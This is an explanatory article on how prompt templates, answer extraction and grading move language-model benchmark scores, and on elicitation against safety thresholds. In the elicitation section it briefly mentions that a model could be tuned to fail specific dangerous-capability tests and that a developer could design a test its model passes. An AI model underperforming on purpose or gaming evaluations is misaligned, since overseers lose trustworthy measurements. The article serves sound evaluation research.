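# Prompt-template variance and designed elicitation prompts in evaluating language models

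## Background: why a test score depends on the prompt

A large language model is a program that continues text. To measure what it can do, developers and outside evaluators ask it a fixed set of questions and report the share it answers correctly. Each question is part of a longer text, the prompt, which may also include an instruction, a few solved examples, and labels such as "Question:" and "Answer:". The evaluator chooses all of this, and the choice affects the score. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) changed the layout of their prompts but not the meaning, and the accuracy of Meta's LLaMA-2-13B differed by up to 76 percentage points on the same task.

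Evaluators deal with this in two ways. Some run the test under many prompts and report how the scores are distributed. Others refine a single prompt to get the strongest performance they can, which is common in tests for dangerous capabilities.

### One question, two layouts

Much of the early argument about prompts concerned Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU), a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. In *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?*, Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets, compared the prompts that three evaluation programs built from the same MMLU question. The table below shows an invented question in the layouts used by two of those programs, the code of the Berkeley team that wrote MMLU and the Evaluation Harness, an open-source library from the non-profit lab EleutherAI.

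| Part of the prompt | Berkeley layout | Harness layout |
|---|---|---|
| Opening line | The following are multiple choice questions (with answers) about astronomy. | (none) |
| Question | Which planet circles the Sun in the least time? | Question: Which planet circles the Sun in the least time? |
| Heading over the options | (none) | Choices: |
| Options | A. Venus, B. Mercury, C. Mars, D. Neptune | A. Venus, B. Mercury, C. Mars, D. Neptune |
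| Last line | Answer: | Answer: |

A person would take these for the same question, but the model receives two different strings. It splits each string into tokens (words or pieces of words) and uses the whole sequence to compute a probability for every possible next token. An extra label changes those probabilities, usually a little but sometimes enough to make a different answer the most likely.

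The evaluator still has to turn the probabilities into a score, and the programs differ more in how they do this than in their prompts. The Berkeley code compares only the probabilities of the letters A, B, C and D and takes the most likely one as the model's answer. HELM, an evaluation program from Stanford and the third in the comparison, lets the model generate text and checks whether that text is the right letter. The January 2023 version of the Harness scored each complete answer ("B. Mercury") by summing the log probabilities of its tokens, with the option of dividing by the number of tokens to correct for length. If the most likely token after "Answer:" is a stray word, but the correct letter, B, is the most likely of the four letters, the Berkeley code gives a point and HELM gives none. Evaluators make stray words less common by putting solved examples before the question, normally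 five for MMLU.

Companies that sell access to their models often withhold the probabilities, so evaluators now mostly let the model write a reply and then find the answer in it, a step called extraction. Mai and Liang (2024), in *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM*, had trouble with Claude 3, which replied in full sentences when they wanted one letter, and they had to add an instruction for that model alone. Taking the first token of the reply as the answer is easy but unreliable. *My Answer is C* (2024) describes replies that open with a pleasantry such as "Sure", or with a refusal. *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (2025) gives the example "A possible answer could be C", where the first token is a valid option but not the one the model chose. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot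 Interfaces* (2026) uses a more careful procedure. A script first tries a list of text patterns in order, such as "the answer is" followed by a letter. A small language model then reads the question and the reply and returns the letter it finds. The script's result is used only when the small model returns nothing.

The last step is grading. For a multiple-choice question, the evaluator compares the extracted letter with the key. For an open question, the evaluator needs either a rule for what counts as a match or a second model that judges whether the reply means the same as the reference answer. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, point out that a rigid rule will mark a correct answer wrong if the template leads the model to phrase it unusually. A low score under one template may therefore reflect the grading, so evaluators comparing templates should use the same extraction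 and grading for all of them and read some of the replies marked wrong.

### Items, templates and scores

An *item* is one question or task in a test. A *prompt template* is the fixed text and layout into which the evaluator inserts each item. Each column of the table above shows one template with one item in it. Templates can differ by much more than a label. In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026), one variant moves the instruction, another adds three solved examples, a third asks for step-by-step reasoning before the answer letter, and a fourth has no instruction. A *template pool* is the stated set of templates that an evaluator wants to generalise over.

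Polo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs*, supply a convenient notation. Number the templates $i = 1, \dots, I$ and the items $j = 1, \dots, J$. Let $Y_{ij}$ be 1 if the model gets item $j$ right under template $i$, and 0 otherwise. The *template score* is the share of items that the model gets right under one template:

$$S_i = \frac{1}{J}\sum_{j=1}^{J} Y_{ij}$$

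Here is an invented pool of four templates, run on a test of five items.

| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 | Item 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Template 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Template 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Template 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Template 4 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Template 1 scores (1 + 1 + 0 + 1 + 1) / 5, or 80%, and template 2 scores (1 + 0 + 0 + 1 + 0) / 5, or 40%. The model is the same in both rows. An evaluator who happened to write template 2 would report half the score of one who wrote template 1, and both would call their result the model's score on the test.

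The columns also show that the best template overall need not be the best for every item. Template 1 has a higher score than template 4, but the model answers item 3 correctly only under template 4. An evaluator who had run only template 1 might well have concluded that the model could not answer item 3.

Filling in the whole table takes $I \times J$ runs. With a hundred templates and a thousand items, that is 100,000 runs for one model, compared with 1,000 for the usual test with a single template. The extra compute is the main reason most published scores still come from one row.

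### The template as a sample

An evaluator can treat the template in use as one draw from the many that a reasonable person might have written. No single row of the table is then the right one, so the evaluator reports the *performance distribution*, which is the distribution of scores across the pool of templates. In the example, two templates score 60%, one scores 40% and one scores 80%, so the median is 60% and the spread (the highest score minus the lowest) is 40 points. These figures apply only to the stated pool, since adding ten clumsy templates would probably lower the median without any change in the model.

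This practice grew out of a reproducibility problem. In 2023, users of the Open LLM Leaderboard, Hugging Face's public ranking of models, noticed that LLaMA's MMLU score was well below the one in Meta's own paper. Hugging Face traced the gap to the three evaluation programs described above, which gave the same models different scores on the same questions and ranked them differently. Later that year, Sclar and colleagues recommended that researchers report a range of scores across plausible formats instead of a single number, and Mizrahi and colleagues suggested reporting the average over many templates. Polo and colleagues then developed PromptEval, a method that estimates the full distribution of scores from a small part of the table.

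Mai and Liang complained that developers published MMLU scores without enough detail to reconstruct the prompts, and that Google had compared Gemini Ultra under an elaborate prompting method with GPT-4 under the ordinary one. They proposed using the same simple prompt for every model, as far as the models allowed, and making every prompt and reply open to inspection. This makes the scores procedurally comparable, but it does not show how the models would compare under a different standard prompt.

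### The template as an instrument

The other practice treats the template as measuring equipment. If a model fails an item because the prompt cut off half the instructions, the evaluator treats the failure as an equipment fault, repairs the prompt and runs the item again. This work is called *elicitation*: adjusting prompts, tools and settings after training so that a test shows the capability of interest. Changing the prompt takes the least work, but *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), lists several other techniques. An evaluator can give the model a command line or internet access, generate several answers and pick the best, or place the model in a scaffold, a surrounding program that leads it through a task in steps. Some evaluators also count fine-tuning, a further round of training, as elicitation.

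Elicitation as a discipline comes from testing for dangerous capabilities, where evaluators need to know what a model can be made to do, and an average over ordinary prompts doesn't measure this. METR (2024), a non-profit that tests advanced models for autonomous capabilities, gave three reasons in its guidelines for measuring what a model can do after some enhancement. First, someone may modify the model after stealing it or after its developer publishes it. Second, users of a widely deployed model will try a great many prompts, and evaluators can hardly predict the limit of what clever prompting will achieve. Third, outside evaluators may suspect that a developer has tuned the model to fail the particular tasks in the test, and active elicitation makes this harder to do. METR said that the guidelines were based on its experience and that it had not yet used them to carry out a full evaluation.

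The government institute AISI elicits capabilities in its research on cyber attacks, autonomous systems and criminal misuse, partly to estimate what malicious users with different levels of skill could get a model to do. Of the twelve developers covered in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), seven said in their policies that they intended to elicit a model's full capabilities when testing it.

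### Safety thresholds and the two kinds of error

Those policies are why a few points on a test can have consequences outside a leaderboard. A *safety threshold* is a stated level of capability or harmful behaviour at which a developer or regulator requires action. Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, an issue brief from an industry body, distinguishes thresholds based on the computing power used in training, estimated risk, and capability. Computing power is easy to measure but a poor guide to danger. People care about risk, but nobody can yet estimate it reliably. Most developers use capability thresholds.

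Under OpenAI's policy, for example, as METR quotes it, a model reaches the "High" level in biology and chemistry when it can give a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat. OpenAI commits not to deploy such a model until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risk. Anthropic published the first version of its own policy in September 2023, and METR's *Published company policies* lists version 3.4. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish how they define and assess their thresholds, and companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI commit to defining measurable tiers of risk.

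Few of these thresholds are test scores, so a developer has to convert a phrase like "meaningful help to a novice" into a score on some test before comparing results with it. Suppose a developer has done this for the five items above and decided that a score of 70% or more calls for stronger safeguards. The model exceeds that threshold under template 1 but falls well below it under template 2.

If the developer relies on template 2 and the model is capable, the developer releases it without the safeguards, and a user with a better prompt finds what the evaluator missed. A company can restrict a service it runs on its own computers, but it cannot recall a model that it has published or that somebody has stolen. If the developer instead wrongly concludes that the model is capable, it wastes money and time by tightening security and delaying or withholding a useful product to guard against something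 the model could not do.

In most cases the first error looks worse, and METR (2024) built its example evaluation protocol around that judgement. It advised setting early thresholds very conservatively. To limit the cost of a false alarm, it also proposed that a developer whose model crosses a threshold should often pause and run better tests before paying for expensive precautions. METR acknowledged that this has a weakness, because a developer that may design a new test after failing the old one has the motive and the opportunity to design one that its model will pass.

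Elicitation makes an underestimate less likely but still possible, and it can also produce an overestimate. METR acknowledges that its own guidelines can result in either error. They tell evaluators to correct "spurious" failures, which come from a bug, a refusal or another easily fixed fault, and to let real failures stand. The score will be too low if an evaluator overlooks a fixable fault, and too high if they excuse a real failure as spurious. A model can also score too high because it memorised the answers in training or because faulty grading code gives credit for wrong solutions.

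## Deciding what the score has to describe

An evaluator can call a score too low or too high only after deciding what the score is meant to estimate. Running more templates does not make that decision, because the evaluator still has to choose which figure from the resulting distribution of scores to compare with the threshold.

Suppose a developer has a 200-item test of some hazardous skill and has decided that a score of 60% calls for stronger safeguards. It runs its model with 100 different templates, and the scores are roughly normally distributed, with a mean of 52% and a standard deviation of 4 percentage points. About two thirds of the templates score between 48% and 56%. The 95% quantile of a normal distribution is 1.645 standard deviations above the mean, which is 52 + 1.645 × 4, or about 58.6%. The highest of 100 scores is on average about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean,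 or about 62%.

| Quantity | Value in the example | Whose experience it describes |
|---|---|---|
| 5% quantile | 45.4% | A careless or unlucky user |
| Median | 52% | An ordinary user |
| Mean | 52% | Many users averaged together; also the usual basis for comparing models |
| 95% quantile | 58.6% | A skilled user, if the pool contains what skilled users write |
| Best in pool | about 62% | Someone who tries all 100 templates and keeps the best |
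| Best achievable by design | unknown from the pool | A determined attacker |

The model exceeds the threshold with the best template in the pool but falls short on each of the four quantities above that row. A developer that sees all the scores before choosing a quantity can in effect choose the verdict. *Best Practice*, a July 2026 guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (nine countries and the European Union), recommends preregistration, in which evaluators write down and approve their experiments and a draft of the report before testing starts. The choice of quantity belongs in the preregistration.

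### Ordinary and careless users

The mean and the median are equal in the example because the distribution is symmetric. They differ when many templates fail outright. If 60 templates scored 0% and 40 scored 50%, the mean would be 20%, a score that no template produced, and the median would be 0%. The mean would still correctly predict the overall success rate across many users who each picked a template at random. The median would better describe what a typical user could expect.

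Either figure describes real users only as well as the pool does. For a model that will serve customers, the Network's guide recommends prompts close to the ones customers will write. The template that comes with a test may be a poor substitute. *State of What Art?* (Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues, 2024) tested four early OpenAI models on ten simple language tasks, using both the original instructions and a large set of paraphrases. In 72.5% of cases, the models scored higher with the original instructions than their estimated average over the paraphrases, and davinci scored 21 points higher on average. People who build a test probably phrase its instructions better than most users would. The original instructions may also have appeared in the models' training data.

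For a product that has to work for everybody, the low end of the distribution can matter more than the middle. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) summarises tests of 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, working as agents with software tools. The agents often coped with timeouts and malformed data, yet a trivial rewording of the request could make them fail. Between early 2024 and late 2025, accuracy rose steadily, but the researchers' combined measure of reliability improved only marginally. A rising average is therefore weak evidence that the 5% quantile has risen too.

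That quantile is also flawed, because evaluators tend to remove bad prompts from their pools. An annotator working with Mizrahi and colleagues read every machine-written paraphrase and discarded the incoherent or irrelevant ones, about 10% for one benchmark and 16% for another. This is sensible for measuring sensitivity to wording, but the worst templates left are still competent instructions, so a user who leaves out half the request may get considerably worse results than the 5% quantile.

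### Skilled users and attackers

A developer building a product around one task can try many templates and keep the best, so the best score in the pool is the relevant one for that developer. But it depends on how many templates the pool contains. If the developer in the example had drawn only 20 templates from the same distribution, the expected best score would have been about 59.5%, just under the threshold. With 1,000 templates it would have been about 65%. The 95% quantile would have stayed near 58.6% in all three cases. The best score is therefore hard to interpret without the pool size, and an evaluator comparing two models on their best scores needs to try the same number of templates on each.

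The best score is also partly luck, since the top template on these 200 items may owe its position to a few items that happened to suit it. Mizrahi and colleagues therefore advise developers to check the winning template on new samples of the task.

A determined attacker can read the model's replies, work out what went wrong and write a prompt that no evaluator thought of. For this case the evaluator wants the best score that a designed prompt can achieve, which can't be calculated from the 100 template scores. If a designed prompt scores 65% on held-out items, which nobody used while tuning it, that is evidence that the attacker can do about that well, and the true limit may be higher.

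An attacker can also use a different prompt for each task. In the earlier five-item example, someone who tried all four templates and could recognise success would have solved every item, although the best template scored only 80%. Evaluators often score repeated attempts this way, using a measure called pass@k that counts an item as solved if any of *k* attempts succeeds. The measure makes sense when the attacker can check the result, such as whether a piece of code breaks into a computer. It makes no sense on a four-option multiple-choice test, because a model guessing at random would pick the right letter at least once in 100 attempts on practically every item.

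Official guidance leaves room for confusion over which end of the distribution to report. In January 2026 the US standards agency NIST opened a draft guide, NIST AI 800-2, to public comment, as it announced in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. Princeton University quotes this line from the draft: "high-stakes risk assessments may focus on best- or worst-case behavior". The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science similarly suggests mean accuracy for typical performance and worst-case statistics for assessing risk. The worst case is a low score for an agent handling refunds, but for a test of whether a model can help build a weapon, the worst case for the public is a high score. An evaluator who read "worst-case" as the bottom of the distribution would report 45.4% in the example, even though the safety question concerns scores at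 or above the top.

### The metrics of Mizrahi and colleagues

Mizrahi and colleagues argued that no single summary suits every user, and proposed three. Maximum performance, or MaxP, is the best of the template scores $S_i$:

$$\mathrm{MaxP} = \max_{i} S_i$$

They intended it for developers who will embed user input in a fixed template and can choose that template for the model. Average performance, or AvgP, is their mean over the $I$ templates:

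$$\mathrm{AvgP} = \frac{1}{I}\sum_{i=1}^{I} S_i$$

They wanted the companies that make models to report this as standard practice, because one freak template has little effect on it. The third metric is for someone choosing a model for a platform with many uses, where users write or see the prompts themselves. It starts from a "saturation" score, which is high when the best template is not much better than the average, and multiplies this by the best score to give the Combined Performance Score:

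$$\mathrm{Sat} = 1 - (\mathrm{MaxP} - \mathrm{AvgP}), \qquad \mathrm{CPS} = \mathrm{Sat} \times \mathrm{MaxP}$$

In the invented example, MaxP is 0.62, AvgP is 0.52 and saturation is 0.90, so the combined score is about 0.56.

Mizrahi and colleagues applied the metrics to 16 open models, the largest with 15 billion parameters, and the choice of metric changed the rankings considerably. On a rhyming task, Falcon-Instruct-7B and Vicuna-13B shared first place on MaxP with 0.74, but their averages were only 0.17 and 0.15. Either model was fairly good at rhyming for a developer who could find the right template, but probably useless to a user who typed the first reasonable instruction that came to mind. Across the ten tasks of that benchmark, models built on Meta's LLaMA matched those built on Google's T5 with their best templates but fell behind on average, because they gave almost no correct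 answers to many of the paraphrases. These models are small by present standards, so the size of the gap is weak evidence about current ones.

The combined score is the least useful of the three for safety work. The 0.56 in the example is not a success rate that any user would see, so a developer cannot meaningfully compare it with a threshold of 60%. The combined score can also fall when someone finds a better template. For example, a model with an average of 0.20 and a best score of 0.60 has a combined score of 0.36. If someone adds a template that reaches 0.80, the average of a large pool barely moves, saturation falls to 0.40, and the combined score drops to 0.32. This may be acceptable to a buyer who wants steady behaviour, but it is backwards for an evaluator looking for a dangerous capability, because the model has turned out to be more capable than anyone knew.

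### Reading the 95% quantile as an expert's score

Polo and colleagues, who introduced PromptEval, interpreted three quantiles of performance across prompts. The median is typical performance. The 5% quantile is useful for consumer products, where it shows what someone unfamiliar with prompt engineering might get. They wrote that the 95% quantile can be read as the performance an expert prompt engineer could achieve.

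This last reading, in which the 95% quantile stands for an expert's score, is valid only if the pool contains enough experts' prompts to affect the top twentieth. A quantile is a rank within a pool, and PromptEval takes its pool as given. This limit matters to evaluators with a safety threshold, who may be drawn to the reading because it seems to let them judge skilled misuse from an easily obtained statistical estimate.

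In the example, suppose an expert could write prompts that score 66%. If none of them is in the pool of 100 templates, the 95% quantile is 58.6%, more than seven points too low. If the developer replaces three of the templates with expert ones, the quantile rises only to about 59.7%, because it is now roughly the score of the third-best ordinary template. With ten expert templates, it rises to about 66%. The developer's choice of templates moves the result across the threshold, even though the model and the expert are the same in all three cases.

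Pools of formatting variants fail the condition most clearly. The variants differ in punctuation, spacing and labels, so the highest score in the pool shows which arrangement happened to suit the model. Mizrahi and colleagues report that changing a final full stop to a colon raised one model's score from 4% to 65% on one task and lowered a different model's score from 61% to 19% on another. Nobody could have predicted both results from knowing how to prompt well. An expert would find the better punctuation by trial and error, so a formatting pool captures part of the expert's work. It misses the rest, such as clarifying an ambiguous instruction or adding solved examples after seeing how the model goes wrong.

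Paraphrases written by a model come somewhat closer to an expert's prompts, since they change the wording of the task, but the model writing them usually hasn't seen the tested model's mistakes. An expert works on one model at a time and keeps testing. Even an expert limited to the templates in the pool would tend to end up near the best score rather than the 95% quantile. So for most pools the quantile is better read literally, as the score that one template in twenty exceeds. An evaluator who wants to claim more can ask several skilled people to write prompts for the model and see where the scores of those prompts fall in the distribution.

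### Comparability and elicitation

An evaluator who tunes the prompt to each model learns more about what each can do, but then compares the models on different inputs. NIST's draft lists both comparability and "performance optimization", its term for elicitation, among its principles for designing a test, along with external validity (whether the results carry over to real use) and cost control.

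The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science deals with the conflict by separating the grading of replies from their generation. Grading should always be comparable, with the same criteria and graders for every model. How far to standardise generation, including the prompt and model settings, depends on what the evaluator wants to learn. The Network reasons that a prompt that works badly on a model shows little about what the model could do with a suitable one. The Network's guide also defines elicitation more broadly than much of the safety literature does. Elicitation can aim at whatever level of capability is relevant to the question, not only the upper limit, so an evaluator measuring everyday reliability may still need it.

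Two templates from Mizrahi and colleagues ask for a word without a given letter and differ in a single verb.

| Instruction | Falcon-Instruct-7B | Flan-T5-XL |
|---|---|---|
| Write a word that does not *include* the letter | 81% | 42% |
| Write a word that does not *have* the letter | 19% | 73% |

Falcon leads Flan-T5 by 39 points when both models get the first instruction, and Flan-T5 leads by 54 when both get the second. Both comparisons are standardised, since the two models get the same instruction. If each model gets the instruction that suits it, Falcon leads by 81% to 73%, but if each model's scores are averaged over the two instructions, Flan-T5 leads by 57.5% to 50%. A company that will write its own prompt should compare the models on their best scores. One whose users will phrase their own requests should compare the averages, ideally over many more than two templates.

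Evaluators can standardise the search for a prompt and let the prompt itself vary. MaxP is a simple version of this, because it picks every model's template from the same pool. They could also give each model the same number of hours from the same engineers. Neither is perfectly fair, because the pool or the engineers' habits may suit one model better, but both avoid comparing a carefully tuned model with an untuned one.

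A safety threshold calls for elicitation, but the developer also needs comparable scores when it tests the next version. If the first model scored 52% under a standard template and its successor scores 61% under a tuned one, the developer cannot tell how much of the nine-point gain is due to the new model. Also running the standard template on both models takes 200 more runs in the example and gives a usable trend.

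The same caution applies to comparisons between harnesses. A harness is the program that runs a test. Besides the prompt, it sets how much the model reasons before answering, how many attempts it gets, how much earlier text it can use, and which tools it has. The Network's guide tells evaluators to record such settings, and warns that two companies serving the same model may offer different context lengths and materially different capabilities. When a model's published scores differ between two harnesses, the gap reflects all the differences in how the tests were run, and the prompt may account for very little of it.

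## Measuring how far the template moves the score

To measure a template's effect, researchers change only the template and keep the model, items and scoring the same. The first large studies to do this found that scores often moved by ten points or more. In 2025 Hua and colleagues replied that much of this movement came from how researchers had marked the answers. An evaluator needs to know whether a lower score comes from worse answers, which require a better template, or from a grading script that rejects the same answers in a different form, which requires a better script.

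### Changing only the layout

Sclar and colleagues wrote a grammar, a set of rules that turns one prompt layout into many equivalent ones. Each field of a prompt has a label such as "Passage", a separator such as a colon, and the text itself. The rules change the separators, spacing, label capitalization and numbering style of the options, but not the words. They applied the rules to 53 multiple-choice and classification tasks with 1,000 items each. For each task, they used the same solved examples in the same order with every layout, so the examples could not explain a difference in scores.

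With ten random layouts per task, the median spread was 7.5 points over several models from the LLaMA-2 and Falcon families, and the average was about 10. On a fifth of the tasks, the spread was at least 15 points in every LLaMA-2 setting. Spreads were still large for the larger models and for a Falcon model with instruction tuning, which is extra training on instructions and good responses to them. For two models that were expensive to run, the researchers tried 320 layouts per task with FormatSpread, a search that uses most of its runs on the layouts most likely to be the best or the worst. The median spread was 17.1 points for LLaMA-2-70B and 6.4 for OpenAI's GPT-3.5, though GPT-3.5's spread was 56 points on one task.

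One task asks the model to sort passages by which of four kinds of stereotype they contain. Removing the colons after the words "passage" and "answer" in the template was enough to raise accuracy from 4% to 83%. Random guessing would score about 25%, so at 4% the model was probably giving nearly every passage the same wrong label. The low score is therefore poor evidence that the model couldn't recognise stereotypes.

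The researchers also looked for patterns that would help someone choose a layout, and found few. They took sequences of three layouts, each one edit away from the last, and checked whether accuracy kept rising or kept falling along the sequence. It did so about a third of the time, the same as if the three scores were in random order. Improving a layout one edit at a time is therefore likely to work badly. Good layouts also carried over poorly between models. When one layout beat another on LLaMA-2-7B, it also did so on LLaMA-2-13B in 57% of cases, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

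Comparing models under one fixed prompt layout is risky. When either LLaMA-2-13B or LLaMA-2-70B led by at least two points under one layout, the trailing model had a 14% chance of leading by at least two points under another. In about three quarters of these reversals, both leads were statistically significant, so a researcher could have published either result in good faith.

### Changing the words

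Mizrahi and colleagues varied the instruction itself. They had GPT-3.5 write more than 200 paraphrases per task on average, and altogether tested 20 models on 39 tasks, with about 6.5 million runs. Their main interest was in whether different paraphrases ranked the models in the same order. They measured this with Kendall's $W$. Suppose that $m$ templates each rank $n$ models. The researchers add up the ranks that each model receives, and $D$ is the total of the squared differences between these sums and their mean. Dividing $D$ by the largest value it could take gives

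$$W = \frac{D}{D_{\max}}, \qquad D_{\max} = \frac{m^2\,n\,(n^2-1)}{12}$$

When every template ranks the models in the same order, the best model is always first, the rank sums are as far apart as possible, and $W$ is 1. When the orders are unrelated, the rank sums are nearly equal and $W$ is close to 0.

On ten simple word puzzles, $W$ ranged from 0.27 to 0.54. On 15 harder reasoning tasks it ranged from 0.63 to 0.87, so the rankings agreed better across templates but still not fully. On one of the harder tasks, a model called T0pp ranked first of eleven under one paraphrase and ninth under another. This was one of the most discordant pairs the researchers could find among well over a hundred paraphrases. To check whether the models had seen some of the paraphrases in training, the researchers also tested instructions that people wrote after the models were trained. The rankings were again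 unstable on several tasks.

Some of the most striking examples in the study come from tasks with very few items. Polo and colleagues, who reused the data, count between 26 and 100 items per task for the word puzzles. With 26 items, each item is worth almost four points, so a ten-point gap between two paraphrases is weak evidence of a real difference, though the gaps of 60 points are far too large to be luck.

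### One subject and the whole test

Polo and colleagues ran 15 open models on MMLU with 100 templates, generated following Sclar and colleagues. Within a single subject, most models had an average spread of about 10 points across templates. The template made little difference to scores averaged over all 57 subjects, and Llama-3-70B-Instruct came first with every template. They found no set of templates that suited all the models. Even for one model, a template that did well in one subject often did badly in another. Template rankings were most consistent across subjects for Gemma-7B-it, but its Kendall's $W$ was only 0.45.

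Part of the ten points is probably chance. An MMLU subject has about 250 items on average. Suppose the template makes no difference to 200 of them, and the model gets each of the other 50 right or wrong at random with each template. No template is better than any other, but the template scores will still have a standard deviation of about 1.4 points, and the best and worst of 100 templates will differ by about 7 points. With the same proportion of random items, the difference over all 14,000 MMLU items would be about one point.

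A test for a dangerous capability usually resembles a single MMLU subject more than the whole benchmark, since it may consist of a few hundred questions in one field. Its developers should therefore expect the larger spread seen in single subjects rather than the stability of an average over all 57.

### Why the spread grows with the number of templates

Adding a template can raise the highest score or lower the lowest, but it can't narrow the gap between them. This gap, or spread, therefore tends to grow as an evaluator tries more templates, even though the model stays the same. The table below shows the expected spread if template scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 4 points.

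| Templates tried | Expected spread, in standard deviations | Expected spread, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.3 | 9.3 |
| 10 | 3.1 | 12.3 |
| 20 | 3.7 | 14.9 |
| 100 | 5.0 | 20.1 |
| 500 | 6.1 | 24.3 |

The spread of real scores also grows as more layouts are tested, though the scores are not exactly normally distributed. Sclar and colleagues estimated that going from 10 to 20 layouts would add at least 5 points to the spread on about 17% of their tasks, and described their ten-layout figures as lower bounds.

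Spreads from pools of different sizes are hard to compare, because the spread tends to rise as the pool grows. The median spread of 6.4 points for GPT-3.5 looks close to the 7.5 for the open models, but the first comes from 320 layouts and the second from ten. Dividing each spread by the number of standard deviations a pool of that size is expected to span gives a standard deviation of roughly 1.1 points for GPT-3.5 and 2.4 for the open models. An evaluator who reports a spread should also state the number of templates. The standard deviation is easier to compare because it does not tend to rise with the number of templates.

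### Whether the scoring creates the spread

Hua and colleagues tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 templates each. They attributed much of the reported sensitivity to the template to two common scoring methods.

One is log-likelihood scoring, in which the evaluator compares the probabilities of the possible answers without letting the model write a reply. The Berkeley code for MMLU does this. It works if the model is about to write one of those answers, but one of their templates asks for a reply of the form "I have chosen option [choice]". The table shows invented probabilities for the next token under that template and a simpler one, for an item whose correct answer is B.

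| Next token | Template ending in "Answer:" | Template asking for a sentence |
|---|---|---|
| I | 0.5% | 97% |
| A | 5% | 0.9% |
| B | 80% | 0.3% |
| C | 8% | 0.2% |
| D | 4% | 0.1% |

The model is almost certain to begin its sentence with "I", which leaves little probability for the four letters. A gets the most of it, perhaps because "A" is also a common first word in English. The evaluator marks the item wrong, although the model would have written "I have chosen option B" if allowed to finish. If this happens on most items, the model will appear to choose A nearly every time and will score about 25%. With log-likelihood scoring, Google's Gemma-2 scored between 25% and 90% on a set of school science questions, depending on the template, and this kind of failure would produce a score at the bottom of that range.

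Rigid answer matching also makes the score depend on the template. For questions about stories, Hua and colleagues used a standard rule that counts the words shared by the reply and the reference answer. If the reference is "50 years" and the model writes "Fifty years", they share one of their two words, so the model scores 0.5 for a correct answer. A template that encourages the model to write numbers as words will lower its score on every such item. Mizrahi and colleagues used exact string matching, which is even stricter, for their harder tasks.

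Hua and colleagues then let the models write full replies and had a judge, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, assess each one using the question and the reference answer. The standard deviation of Gemma-2's scores on the science questions fell from 28 points to 0.5. For the four open models, the average correlation between the rankings under different templates rose from 0.30 to 0.92, where 1 means an identical order. On a mathematics test, the rankings were just as stable when a careful script that recognised equivalent expressions replaced the judge.

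Three students also marked the replies to 50 questions per benchmark under all 12 templates, and the judge's marks mostly matched theirs. Two older models showed the same pattern. For Llama-2-7B-Chat, the standard deviation fell from 14 to 1.8 points, and the average score rose from 37% to 56%.

This is good evidence that bad scoring can produce a large false spread, and the earlier data partly support it. Sclar and colleagues scored their open models in two ways. When they compared the probabilities of the valid options, the median spread was 7.5 points. When they required the reply to begin with the correct answer, it was between 12 and 28 points, depending on the model. For the Falcon models, accuracy under the second method had a correlation above 0.93 with the share of replies that contained any valid option, so the low scores came largely from layouts under which the model did not produce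 a recognisable answer.

It is weaker evidence that the remaining 7.5 points were false too. The solved examples in that study showed the model that it should reply with a bare label, so the mismatch in the table above should have been much less common. Llama-2-7B-Chat also differs from the untuned LLaMA-2 models in the earlier study. To settle this, someone would have to let the untuned models write out their replies under the original layouts and mark those replies again.

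The rankings were also less stable on some tests than the headline figures suggest. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the average correlation under the judge was 0.90 for all seven models but only 0.50 for the four open ones. Adding stronger models raises the correlation because they rank highest under any template.

Individual answers can also change while the average stays steady. According to the students' marks, 73% of the questions got the same verdict under all 12 templates. On the other 27%, the model was right under some templates and wrong under others, and on GPQA Diamond this was true of 48% of the questions. In the master's thesis *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, Sadrieh (2026) similarly reports that a single template was rarely the best or the worst on every example. These changes nearly cancel out in an average over many questions, but they matter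 to someone who has one question and can ask it in several ways.

Sometimes the template changes the question, and then neither explanation fits. Mizrahi and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 to compare the lengths of two words. It scored 4% when the words had no quotation marks around them and 70% when they did. Without them, a request to compare the lengths of river and snake appears to be about a river and a snake. A good judge would still mark the model's answer wrong, but an evaluator who read a few replies would probably see the problem at once.

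### Rewording studies from 2026

Two studies from 2026 still found sensitivity in newer models, but neither repeated Hua and colleagues' experiment. In *Same Meaning, Different Scores*, Kostić, Fallon and colleagues (2026) reworded the test questions and kept the template fixed. They used a language model to make two reworded versions, one that replaced words with synonyms and one that rearranged the sentences, for example by turning active sentences into passive ones. They ran 23 models, including GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, on the original and reworded questions.

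Replacing words with synonyms lowered average accuracy on MMLU by 7.7 points, and rearranging sentences lowered it by 1.6 points. Unparsed replies probably did not cause these drops, since every version gave the models the same instructions about how to answer. But some of the synonyms damaged the questions by replacing technical terms. In the researchers' example, the correct option changes from "Hierarchy of needs", the name of a well-known psychological theory, to "Ladder of necessities", which might also make a student who knew the theory hesitate. The rearranged sentences keep the technical terms, so 1.6 points is probably the better estimate of sensitivity to wording alone.

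Larger models lost more accuracy than smaller ones on MMLU, although they lost less on the other two tests. Damaged questions would also explain this, because a model that knows the technical terms loses points when they disappear from the questions, while a model that already scores close to chance can't drop much further. The ranking of the models on MMLU hardly changed.

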